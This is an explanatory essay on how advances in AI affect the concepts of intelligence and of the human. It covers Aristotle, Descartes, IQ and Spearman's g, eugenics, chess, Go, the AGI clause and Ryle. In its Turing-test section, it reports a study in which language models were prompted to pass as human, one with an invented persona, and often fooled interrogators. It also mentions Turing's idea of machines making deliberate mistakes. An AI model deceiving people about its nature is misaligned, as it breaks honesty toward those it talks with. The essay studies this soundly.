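# How advances in AI change the concept of intelligence and the concept of the human

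## What intelligence and being human meant before capable machines

Intelligence, in everyday use, is the ability to learn, reason and cope with unfamiliar problems. Western philosophers long treated something like it, usually called reason, as what sets people apart from everything else on earth, and for most of that time people were the only clear example of it. Artificial intelligence (AI), the branch of computing that builds machines to do what takes intelligence in people, has put both ideas in doubt. Computer programs now hold conversations, pass professional examinations and prove theorems that mathematicians had not proved. Philosophers, psychologists and mathematicians are asking whether the concepts of intelligence and of the human need revising. Both "intelligence" and "human" already had several meanings before any machine could do these things.

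### The rational animal

The phrase "rational animal" goes back to readers of Aristotle, the Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. The argument behind it is in *Nicomachean Ethics*, where Aristotle reasons that what makes a human life good depends on what human beings characteristically do, as the goodness of a flute-player lies in playing the flute. He rules out merely living, which plants also do, and perceiving, which horses and oxen also do. This leaves "an active life of the element that has a rational principle", so he concludes that a good human life is one that uses reason well.

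Aristotle says he is looking for what is "peculiar to man". He assumes that what matters most about a creature is something it shares with no other, and he does not defend this assumption in the passage. If horses turned out to reason, he would have to look elsewhere for the human function, even though nothing about people had changed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* points out that Aristotle does not use the phrase "rational animal" in the passage of the *Politics* traditionally cited for it. In his biology, he distinguishes humans from other animals by a long list of features, including speech, hands, upright posture and hair on both eyelids. He grants other animals a lower degree of practical intelligence. He reserves deliberation, mathematics and philosophy for humans, but not for all of them, since he counts slaves as human and believes they cannot deliberate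 at all. Aristotle therefore names no form of reason that every human has and only humans have.

Later thinkers loosened the tie to biology further, and accepted long before computers that something other than a human could reason. Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian, classed humans as rational substances, together with angels and God. In the eighteenth century, Immanuel Kant preferred to write about "rational beings", of which humans are one example. If what matters is being rational, then non-biological things could qualify and some humans might not, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

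### Descartes's two tests

In 1637 the French philosopher René Descartes asked how anyone could tell a real person from a machine built to look and move like one. He thought this would be impossible for animals because he believed they were already machines, so a clockwork monkey with the right organs would be indistinguishable from a real one. But he thought two tests would settle whether something was a real person.

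Descartes's first test for telling humans from machines was the flexible use of language. He could imagine a machine that uttered words, even words that suited what someone did to it, such as asking what you want when touched in one place and crying out in pain when touched in another. But he could not imagine one that arranged words in new ways to answer the meaning of whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. The second test was versatility. He thought a machine might do some things better than any human, as a clock keeps better time, but would fail at others, showing that it acted from the arrangement of its parts and not from understanding.

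Both tests rested on a claim about mechanisms. Descartes wrote that reason is a universal instrument, useful in every kind of situation, whereas a mechanical part needs a particular arrangement for each action. He thought life presents far too many situations for any machine to contain a part for each. He called such a machine "morally impossible", meaning impossible for all practical purposes, but did not say that the idea contradicted itself. His conclusion is thus partly an estimate of what engineers could build, and what they do build can prove it wrong. His premise that each action needs its own arrangement was reasonable for clockwork, but it fails for a general-purpose computer, which runs any number of programs on the same parts.

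Descartes did not say what to conclude if a machine passed his tests, because he was sure none would. One could conclude that the machine had reason, or that the tests had worked only because nothing on earth except humans could talk. Descartes would have had a motive to choose the second answer, since he held that the rational soul could not arise from matter and that God had to create it separately. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who proposed conversation as a test for machines in 1950, leaned towards the first.

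Descartes also thought that people differ in memory, quickness and imagination but not in reason, which is complete in each of them because it is what makes them human. This view is very different from the modern idea of intelligence as a score.

### How intelligence became a quantity

The philosopher Stephen Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, describes a historic shift from faculties that all humans possess equally, such as "mind", to a faculty that some possess more than others. Writers used the English word "intelligence" rather little until the late nineteenth century, and its use grew with that shift. Minton (1998), in *Introduction to New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level*, recounts that Francis Galton, the English scientist who first tried to measure intelligence, thought it depended on the sharpness of the senses. On this theory, a person who could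 tell very similar weights or tones apart was likely to be clever.

In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, the French psychologist Alfred Binet (1905) set out to measure a child's capacity "in order to know whether he is normal or retarded", so that schools could give special teaching to those who needed it. His test was a series of short, varied tasks. Binet thought the most important faculty by far was judgment, which he also called good sense or the ability to adapt oneself to circumstances. His work led to the idea of a "mental age", the age at which an average child manages the same tasks. The original intelligence quotient, or IQ, was mental age divided by real age and multiplied by 100, so an eight-year-old who performed like a typical ten-year-old scored 125. Modern tests drop the division and set the average at 100 and the standard deviation,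 a measure of spread, at 15. Both kinds of score measure how a person performs relative to other people.

The evidence that the tasks measure one thing came from the English psychologist Charles Spearman, in *General Intelligence*, published in 1904. Spearman compared how boys at a preparatory school ranked in their lessons, in music, and in telling two nearly identical tones apart. He expressed the agreement between each pair of rankings as a correlation, a number that is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

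| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

Every correlation in the table is positive. Boys who did well in Latin and Greek tended to do well in mathematics and even at hearing small differences of pitch. The correlations also shrink fairly regularly towards the right and the bottom, as one would expect if all six abilities drew on a single common factor to different extents. In that case, the correlation between any two abilities should equal the product of their correlations with the factor. This roughly holds if the correlations with the factor are 0.96 for classics, 0.86 for French, 0.80 for English, 0.74 for mathematics, 0.68 for pitch and 0.65 for music, which are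 round figures and not Spearman's own. Classics times French gives 0.83, English times music gives 0.52, and all fifteen products are within 0.07 of the figures in the table.

Spearman concluded that dissimilar mental abilities correlate only because they share "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". Psychologists now call the statistical factor g. The chief correlation in this series came from only 22 boys, and Spearman asked for far more evidence before anyone accepted the law in general. Later testing has found the same pattern of positive correlations, and g typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the differences between people on a given mental test. Its cause is still unsettled. It could be one capacity of the brain or, as Spearman allowed with "group of Functions", many overlapping ones that tend to go together. Because g is calculated from differences between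 people, it could not be found if everyone scored the same, even if they reasoned as well as before.

The American psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923) that "intelligence is what the tests test." He meant this as a narrow starting point, to hold only until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it, though people often quote it as if it were a joke or a confession. He compared intelligence to power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time, and special abilities to the machines that put the power to use. Some competent army surgeons scored low on the army's tests. On Boring's account, they had the knowledge and skill they needed but had taken longer to acquire them.

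Boring also wrote that an animal's success in a maze does not count as a measure of intelligence in this sense until someone shows that it correlates with the common factor. This point bears on any unfamiliar test-taker. The year before, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) had similarly complained in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* that readers take the test for something like a foot rule because its results come as numbers. People know how to isolate length and can find it in both soldiers and bricks, but nobody had isolated intelligence in that way. Psychologists had built the scale from human performances, and its scores had a known meaning only for humans.

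### Ranking people by intellect

Measurement of this kind had a political history before and after Binet. Cave traces it back to Plato's *Republic*, which proposed a philosopher as the ideal ruler. Plato's pupil Aristotle, in the *Politics*, used the possession of reason to defend the existing rule of men over women, masters over slaves, and humans over animals. The idea that reason justifies rule then lost influence for most of two thousand years, while Christian Europe valued piety above intellect and kings ruled by divine or inherited right. It regained influence from the seventeenth century, when republicans wanted an aristocracy of talent and colonial powers wanted a justification for conquest. The colonial powers argued that peoples they considered mentally inferior were unfit to govern themselves or their land.

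Researchers measured skulls as a stand-in for mental ability until the middle of the nineteenth century, when evidence showed that the method did not work. Galton argued in 1869 that ability was hereditary and determined success in life, and he later coined the word "eugenics" for improving human stock through selective breeding. In the United States, psychologists in the eugenics movement adopted Binet's intelligence test. Lewis Terman of Stanford, who published the revised Stanford-Binet test in 1916, predicted that experiments would reveal "enormously significant racial differences in general intelligence". The US Army tested 1.75 million people during the First World War, and Carl Brigham of Princeton used the results in 1923 to rank Europeans and Black Americans in a racial order. Brigham later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial difference was baseless, but by then, according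 to Cave, it had helped bring about much stricter immigration laws.

Cave takes no position on the science of general intelligence, and he is right to separate the science from its political use. A correlation can be real even if eugenicists cite it, and Binet intended his test to get help for children. "Intelligent" both describes and praises a person, and people have repeatedly inferred that the more intelligent are entitled to more. Cave suggests that this habit also influences the fear of superintelligent machines, since people whose privileges rested on a claim to superior intellect have the most to lose from a more intelligent rival. He does not test this hypothesis, and a person could fear powerful machines for other reasons.

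### What a large language model is

Most of the recent argument is about large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with very many adjustable values. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Nearly all LLMs use a design called the transformer, which lets the network use any earlier part of the text when it predicts the next token. To produce text, the system picks a likely token, adds it to the run and repeats. During training, the network predicts tokens across an enormous body of human writing, and after each prediction an automatic procedure adjusts the values to make the token that followed a little more probable. Developers then usually train the model further, on examples of good answers and by rewarding successful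 ones, so that it answers questions, works through problems and carries out tasks with other software.

Researchers disagree about how to describe what language models do. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue that these models automate language, not cognition, and that greater scale makes them more convincing without giving them knowledge. They describe accurately how the models produce output, but that isn't enough to support their conclusion, because a procedure for choosing the next word doesn't show what a network must compute internally to choose well. Segessenmann and Stadelmann (2026), in *AI*, attribute the rival definitions of artificial intelligence more to philosophical assumptions than to disagreement over evidence. They cautiously define AI as the simulation of behaviour that people usually associate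 with human intelligence.

### Three questions, and three senses of "human"

That definition mentions humans, which makes it easy to confuse three separate questions: what intelligence is, whether humans are the standard for measuring it, and whether it makes us human. Binet's good sense, Spearman's common factor and Descartes's all-purpose instrument are different answers to the first, and the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle would later doubt that the word names an inner thing at all. On the second, IQ uses humans as the standard by construction, and Descartes did the same when he set the dullest speaker as the pass mark. But such a standard can be a mere convenience, as when engineers rated steam engines in horsepower without supposing that power was a property of horses. On the third, Aristotle and Descartes thought that reason did make us human. Someone could credit an LLM with a great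 deal of intelligence, measure it against people for want of a better scale, and still deny that being human ever depended on intelligence.

In biology, being human means belonging to the species *Homo sapiens*, which depends on having human parents or at least a place in the human network of reproduction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no inner property is required, since evolution works through variation and people who lack language, for instance, are still members of the species. The philosopher David Hull allowed that an organism made by scientists might qualify if it had offspring with ordinary humans. By this standard, an LLM is not human however well it talks, and people remain human even when a machine outperforms them.

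People also use "human" for whatever distinguishes us, as when they call humour or language distinctively human. Which traits qualify depends on what we are compared with. Language and an understanding of oneself as a moral agent are good candidates if we compare ourselves with the other animals on earth, but a comparison with something new can change the answer without any change in us. "Human" can also refer to a kind of worth, as when someone calls a prison inhuman or appeals to human dignity. Many philosophers have tied that worth to reason, which raises a hard question about the worth of people with severe cognitive disabilities.

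A trait can be essential to humans without being unique to them, though arguments about AI often treat the loss of a distinction as the loss of something essential. Being a closed figure, for example, is essential to triangles, but squares are closed figures too. A trait can also be unique without being essential. If Aristotle was right that only humans have hair on both eyelids, that trait is unique to humans, yet nobody thinks it essential. Aristotle looked for something peculiar to humans, so he excluded perception because horses and oxen share it. If some machines reason, his method would exclude reason as well. Without his requirement that the trait be peculiar to humans, one can still hold that a human life without reasoning would lack something central, whatever else can reason.

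## What was said of intelligence when machines passed its tests

Anyone who still accepts Aristotle's requirement has a reason to narrow the idea of intelligence whenever a machine gains a new ability. Many people think this has already happened. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, Deni Ellis Béchard reports a friend's view that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike or even superhuman in intelligence. Dropping a test of intelligence once a machine has passed it is usually called moving the goalposts. For chess, Go and conversation, enough records survive of what people said before and after machines passed the test to check whether they did this.

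### Turing's game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game, because he thought the question too meaningless to discuss. A man and a woman exchange typed messages with an interrogator, who cannot see or hear them and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and the question becomes whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. In most later versions, the interrogator instead exchanges messages with a machine and a person, each trying to be judged the human.

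Turing treated success at the game as evidence of thought, not as a definition of it, and he believed failure would show little. He pointed out that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by his slow, inaccurate arithmetic, and he allowed that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it lost. He called this objection to the game "a very strong one", but he thought it would cause no trouble if a machine did play well.

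Turing made two forecasts for around the year 2000. The first was that computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. People often treat these figures as the pass mark, though Turing gave them only as a prediction. The second was that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". People still dispute such claims. When Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* that current AI has general intelligence, the blog post *Turing cycles* replied that human-level intelligence is a "grab bag of abilities", so AI has it in one sense but not in another.

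Turing expected people to resist the idea that machines could think. He described one objection, which he called "heads in the sand", as the hope that machines cannot think because the consequences would be too dreadful. He suspected that most people shared this feeling, especially intellectuals, since they value thinking most and base their belief in human superiority on it. He thought it called for consolation more than refutation. He also listed things that people said no machine would ever do, including having a sense of humour, learning from experience and enjoying strawberries and cream. He observed that explaining how a machine might do one of them seldom impressed anyone, because they thought the method, being mechanical, was "really rather base".

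### Chess

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's page *Herbert Simon*. In a 1958 paper on chess programs, Simon, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They did not say that the machine had to play as people do, but they may have assumed it, since according to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's they aimed to imitate the way grandmasters play.

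The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made a bolder prediction in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), in a passage that Davis quotes in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter speculated that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence and be as temperamental as a person. If offered a game, it might answer, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." In the same book, Hofstadter credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with a well-known description of moving the goalposts: AI is whatever hasn't been done yet.

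In February 1996 Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM, won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who recovered to win the match. Time's *Kasparov Deep Blue Funk* calls that single loss "species-defining". A stronger Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997 by 3.5 points to 2.5. Chabris notes in *Brave New Chess World* that it was the first match Kasparov had ever lost. The machine worked mostly by search. It examined about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in a typical three-minute turn, and chose the move that led to the best outcome it could find.

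After Kasparov's first loss to Deep Blue, The Spokesman-Review quoted Hofstadter as saying, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, because one can play chess without deep thinking just as one can fly without flapping wings. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997) admitted telling his students a year earlier that computers would not challenge the best players for many years, and remarked on how many people were now rushing to deny that Deep Blue was intelligent. He used the same comparison with flight to reach the opposite conclusion, arguing that to deny that Deep Blue really thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane really flies because it doesn't flap its wings. The two men agreed about what Deep Blue did but disagreed about whether "thinking" names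 a result, as "flying" does, or a way of achieving it, as "flapping" does.

Hofstadter cared how a machine reached its result because he had gone into AI to find out how people think, and a machine that won by other means did not help him. In a 2013 profile by James Somers, excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he asks, "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" By then he was well outside the mainstream of the field, according to The Dish's *An Architect Of A.I* (2013).

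Large language models later changed Hofstadter's opinion of machines. In a 2023 interview he said that he would never have expected deep thinking to come out of a network in which signals travel only one way, and that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. In 1996 he had revised his opinion of chess and kept his low opinion of the machine. His later change of mind counts against the idea that he would always find a reason to exclude machines.

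### Go and Moravec's paradox

After Deep Blue, Go became the game that machines could not play. It has too many possible moves for a search like Deep Blue's to work. Two months after Kasparov's defeat, George Johnson wrote in the *New York Times* that a computer victory over a human Go champion would be a sign that AI was beginning to be as good as the real thing. He quoted the astrophysicist Piet Hut, who thought such a victory might take a hundred years or longer.

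In March 2016, less than nineteen years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. Like Deep Blue, AlphaGo searched through possible moves, but neural networks guided its search by suggesting promising moves and estimating who was ahead. The networks had learned to do this from human games and then from games the program played against itself. This made it harder to dismiss AlphaGo as a mere calculator, but the discussion still moved on. According to the review *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence*, which compares neural networks with the brain, questions about machines' similarity to humans "shifted smoothly" once machines had matched people at such tasks.

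Moravec's paradox, rather than wounded pride, explains some of these changes of mind. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them so good at it that people don't notice the work involved. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people do it slowly and with effort. They therefore regarded chess as the highest form of intelligence, but didn't think that recognising a pawn and picking it up took any.

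If Moravec is right, how difficult a task seems to people is a poor guide to how much it demands of a machine, and some famous tests of intelligence were bad choices before any machine passed them. Moravec's paradox is less reliable for predicting what machines will do next, because it rests on selected examples, and nobody remarks on the many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both. Machines have also improved at perception. According to Scientific American, a vision model exceeded estimated human performance at classifying objects in 2015, though naming what is in a photograph requires much less than clearing a table.

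### The Turing test in 2025

Machines took longer to pass tests of conversation. In earlier versions of the three-party test, interrogators spotted older language models more than 90 per cent of the time. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reported a different result, first released in 2025. The study recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each game, an interrogator chatted with two witnesses at once on a split screen, knowing that only one was human. After at most five minutes, the interrogator had to say which one. The analysis covers 1,023 games.

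Jones and Bergen mainly tested GPT-4.5, made by OpenAI, and Llama 3.1, made by Meta. They ran each with two prompts, the instructions given to a model before the chat begins. In the plain prompt, they told the model that it was about to take a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and they added background such as recent news. In the persona prompt, they also told it to behave like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, they included GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with the plain prompt, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. The table gives the percentage of games in which interrogators took the machine for the human.

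| System | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1, persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1, plain | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5, plain | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o, plain | 17 | 25 | 21 |

A machine that nobody could tell from a person would score 50 per cent. With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 scored significantly higher in both groups, so interrogators picked it over the real human more often than not. Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with fifteen minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used its successor, GPT-5, which scored 59 per cent. Llama scored 56 per cent and ELIZA 17.

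Turing's forecast set a low bar. He predicted that interrogators would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time, so a machine meets his figure by fooling them in 30 per cent of games. GPT-4.5 did that overall even with the plain prompt, a quarter of a century later than he predicted. ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s, came within three percentage points of that figure among the Prolific participants. Some participants judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI.

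Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Turing had in mind a different sort of question, and his examples included an addition sum, a chess problem and a request for a sonnet. Interrogators most often cited style, such as a typing error, as the reason for their verdicts. Verdicts tended to be more accurate when the interrogator judged a witness to be human because it did not know something. Turing had foreseen a little of this, since he thought a well-programmed machine would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic.

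Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test now measures how humanlike a machine seems, and intelligence only indirectly. Bergen's reason, given in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, is that everyone already knows AI can answer many questions faster and more accurately than people can. Tanya Klowden and the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) write in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that the chess test was largely abandoned once engines could win "mindlessly", and that the Turing test stopped being the gold standard once language models had passed it.

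### When it is fair to drop a test

Dropping a test is legitimate if a machine's success shows that the test measured something narrower than people had believed, but defensive if the only objection is that a machine passed. Psychologists would call the first case a failure of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the trait it is meant to measure. People may say "that wasn't really intelligence" in either case, but one can ask whether they would say the same of a human who passed.

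If someone beat every grandmaster but could learn nothing else and could not say what checkmate was, people would conclude that someone can be brilliant at chess without much general intelligence. After the 1996 match, Davis pointed out that Deep Blue was like this, since it could not say whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one. Strong human players have to learn, plan and judge, because no human can look at 200 million positions a second. Skill at chess is therefore some evidence of those abilities in people, but Deep Blue showed fairly clearly that the skill can exist without them. Boring had made the same point about animals in mazes. Hofstadter was right to give up his criterion, because it depended on the claim that no narrow program could win, which Deep Blue disproved.

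Some objections to Deep Blue were defensive, however. An article in the Washington Examiner claimed that computers do not think when they play chess or do anything else: "They simply calculate." This objection does not fault chess as a test. It would disqualify any computer, whatever it did, unless calculation can amount to thought, and the article would need a further argument to show that it cannot. Turing had described the same complaint about base methods decades before. Kasparov was less confident that calculation and thought are distinct. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he recalled a pawn sacrifice by Deep Blue that struck him as wonderfully human, though he later learned that the machine had simply calculated far enough ahead to establish that it would regain the pawn.

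For decades before a machine passed the Turing test, critics had said that human judges are too easily fooled, citing ELIZA as an example. Jones and Bergen's experiment also gives evidence against the test's validity, because if a witness can lose by knowing too much, the test is not measuring intelligence alone. GPT-4.5's human opponents lost almost three quarters of their games, but nobody would infer that they lacked intelligence. Jones and Bergen suggest that these people might have done as well as the machine if told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

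That is a good reason to stop treating the test as a measure of intelligence. But if passing shows little, then the many years in which machines failed showed little either, and sceptics can no longer cite them as evidence that machines lacked intelligence. What the models did is also not trivial. A program that keeps up a fifteen-minute conversation with a suspicious stranger, whether or not the stranger asks about chess, does what Descartes thought no machine could do.

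The demand for a harder Turing test is more difficult to judge. One commenter on *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, would not say that AI had passed until it did so under further conditions. Jones and Bergen themselves propose expert interrogators, rewards for correct answers and conversations lasting hours. Turing left most of this open, so none of it contradicts him, and a longer test with practised judges would probably reveal more. But people can ask for a longer test after every success. It would be fairer to set the conditions, and say what a pass would mean, before running the test.

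The case of Go is also ambiguous. People often discounted AlphaGo in 2016 because it could only play Go. Deep Blue had already shown by 1997 that a machine could excel at one game and do nothing else, so anyone who then proposed Go as the next test of real intelligence should have foreseen the objection. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, by Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023), later gave a better reason for doubt. It describes a program trained to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. The trained program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo by luring it into blunders, though it plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. This suggests that KataGo's grasp of the game is patchier than its results imply. KataGo may still have some grasp of the game, since human experts also have blind spots, though seldom such large ones.

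People who make the charge also often treat everyone who ever proposed or dropped a test as one person. Hofstadter did propose a test and later drop it, but Simon, who had claimed more for chess than almost anyone, did not disown it after Deep Blue. In *The Implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), he and Toshinori Munakata discussed what AI could learn from the match. If one researcher proposes a test and another later rejects it, neither has necessarily moved the goalposts. The motive Turing suspected does seem to exist, since the psychologists Santoro and Monin found that people who read about AI rate the traits machines lack as more essential to being human. But someone with that motive can still have a good reason to reject a test, as Deep Blue's critics did when they pointed out that it could do little besides play chess.

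Klowden and Tao name the next test before machines have passed it. They suggest that the ability to explain and defend the process behind a proof or an artwork is still a workable sign of understanding, but they ask whether people would have to change the test again if a later AI could do this convincingly.

### A definition with money attached

The move away from judging machines by single tasks helped to produce a new goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term goes back to 1997, the year of Deep Blue's victory, and Scientific American attributes its later popularity to the wish to judge machines across many kinds of task. AGI soon became commercially important. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI said that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights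 to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI.

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes how the two companies dealt with the difficulty of knowing when AGI had been achieved. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is too loose for a contract. According to documents reported in December 2024, an agreement from the previous year counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to earn its earliest investors the maximum profits due to them, about $100 billion. As a test of intelligence this has very poor construct validity, because OpenAI could pass it with a dull program that had a huge market, or fail it with a brilliant one that it gave away.

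In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. OpenAI announced that its revenue-sharing agreement with Microsoft would remain until the panel did so. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one, so both had a financial interest in where the threshold for AGI was set, apart from any feelings about human uniqueness.

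The AGI clause ended before a panel could rule. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership*, announced on 27 April 2026, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so the payments no longer depend on whether OpenAI has reached AGI. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison and the independent analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) take this to be the end of the AGI clause. On 3 September, at a briefing on the new model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that the company had reached AGI. He added, "Welcome to the AGI era," as quoted in Insider Monkey's *OpenAI Declares “AGI Era” With Astra Launch*.

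## What kind of concept intelligence is

Brockman's belief that OpenAI has reached AGI would be hard to check even with full information about GPT-6 Astra, because people disagree about what kind of thing intelligence is. The word might express a judgement that someone has done something well. It might name a job that many kinds of machinery could do. It might apply only when the machinery does the job in the right way, or only to something that can also decide which jobs are worth doing. Philosophers have defended all four views, which give humans very different roles in measuring machines.

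### Doing things intelligently

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) treats "intelligently" as a description of how someone does something, like "carefully". He rejected the idea, which he traced chiefly to Descartes, that an intelligent action is an ordinary bodily movement with a hidden act of thinking behind it, and called this picture of the mind the "ghost in the machine". One of his examples is a clown who trips and tumbles much as a clumsy man does, but on purpose, after rehearsal and where the children can see him. The spectators admire the tumbling itself and need not suppose a second, invisible performance in the clown's head.

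Ryle's main argument is a regress. If an action were intelligent only when intelligent planning came before it, the planning would need earlier intelligent planning, since people can also plan well or badly. This would go on without end, so nobody could ever begin. Some activity must therefore be intelligent in its own right, and Ryle saw no reason why it should always be theorising. People argued soundly before Aristotle wrote down the rules of argument, and a witty person can make good jokes without being able to explain how. The philosopher Jason Stanley has replied that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is true, and has accused Ryle of attacking a straw man, as Kremer (2017) recounts in *Ryle's "Intellectualist Legend" in Historical Context*. But Stanley's view doesn't require a separate act of planning before acting, since people can use knowledge without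 first rehearsing it.

According to Ryle, intelligence requires more than performing well. A clock keeps good time and a trained circus seal does its tricks flawlessly, but people credit the clockmaker and the trainer. An intelligent agent has "not merely to satisfy criteria, but to apply them". A skilled person is ready to notice and correct lapses, improve on successes and learn from other people's examples. One can look for these traits in a machine, and a program that finds and repairs a gap in its own proof does more than the clock or the seal.

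In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) denies that any such behaviour could be enough. He argues that people decide whether a language model's output is correct and answer for the consequences, so the model makes no commitments, however capable it becomes. He therefore considers it a category mistake to credit the model with general intelligence. The term comes from Ryle, who gives the example of a visitor who has seen all the colleges and libraries of Oxford and then asks where the university is. Fenoglio may be right about who is responsible for what a model writes, but ability does not depend on responsibility. For example, a trainee accountant who has no authority to sign the accounts can still find the errors in them.

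The philosopher Tim Crane uses a view like Ryle's to argue against any ranking of minds in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, an interview with Arnold (2026). He starts from the claim that intelligence is an evaluative concept, like rationality or morality, which people use to judge actions, thoughts and writings. Someone who thinks stupidly is still thinking, so "intelligent" can't name the process of thinking. The word also applies beyond mathematics and logic, since a person who is poor at both may understand well what motivates other people. People call this emotional intelligence, and Crane thinks it has no deep psychological nature, because judgements about it depend so much on context. He thinks those who reserve the word "intelligence" for what IQ tests measure have merely stipulated a narrow meaning.

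Crane says that scientists can still study the capacities people use in thinking, but that there is no such thing as intelligence in general whose nature they could discover and then program into a computer. He concludes that no single scale ranks people, animals and machines, with the philosopher David Chalmers at the top and a bacterium at the bottom, and that there is no such thing as superintelligence.

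The early steps of the argument are persuasive, but they don't establish the conclusion. An evaluative concept can support rankings once people agree on a standard. "Good at chess" is an evaluation, and chess players have numerical ratings calculated from their results. Under the usual formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 per cent of the available points. Predictions can be ranked too. If Anyone Builds It's *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* argues that there is, roughly speaking, only one really good way to score how well a mind or machine predicts. A common rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If it rains, a forecast that gave rain an 80 per cent chance scores −0.32 in base 2, and one that gave it 50 per cent scores −1, which is worse.

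Ranking intelligence becomes difficult when the ranking has to combine tasks. Suppose a model scores 90 out of 100 at proving theorems and 40 at calming a quarrel, and a person scores 60 and 80. If the tasks count equally, the person wins by 70 to 65. If proofs count three times as much, the model wins by 77.5 to 65. No fact about the model or the person determines the weights, so in cases like this Crane is right. But if the model did better at both tasks, it would rank higher under any weighting. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularized the word "superintelligence", uses it to mean an intellect that greatly outperforms people in virtually every domain of interest. This definition requires only task-by-task comparisons, not a single scale, so Crane's argument doesn't rule out superintelligence.

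Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion from the pattern of machines' abilities. They expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and even within one domain to combine great insight with errors that few humans would make. Their case against a single line of progress would weaken if those errors disappeared, but Crane's would not, because it concerns what the word "intelligence" means.

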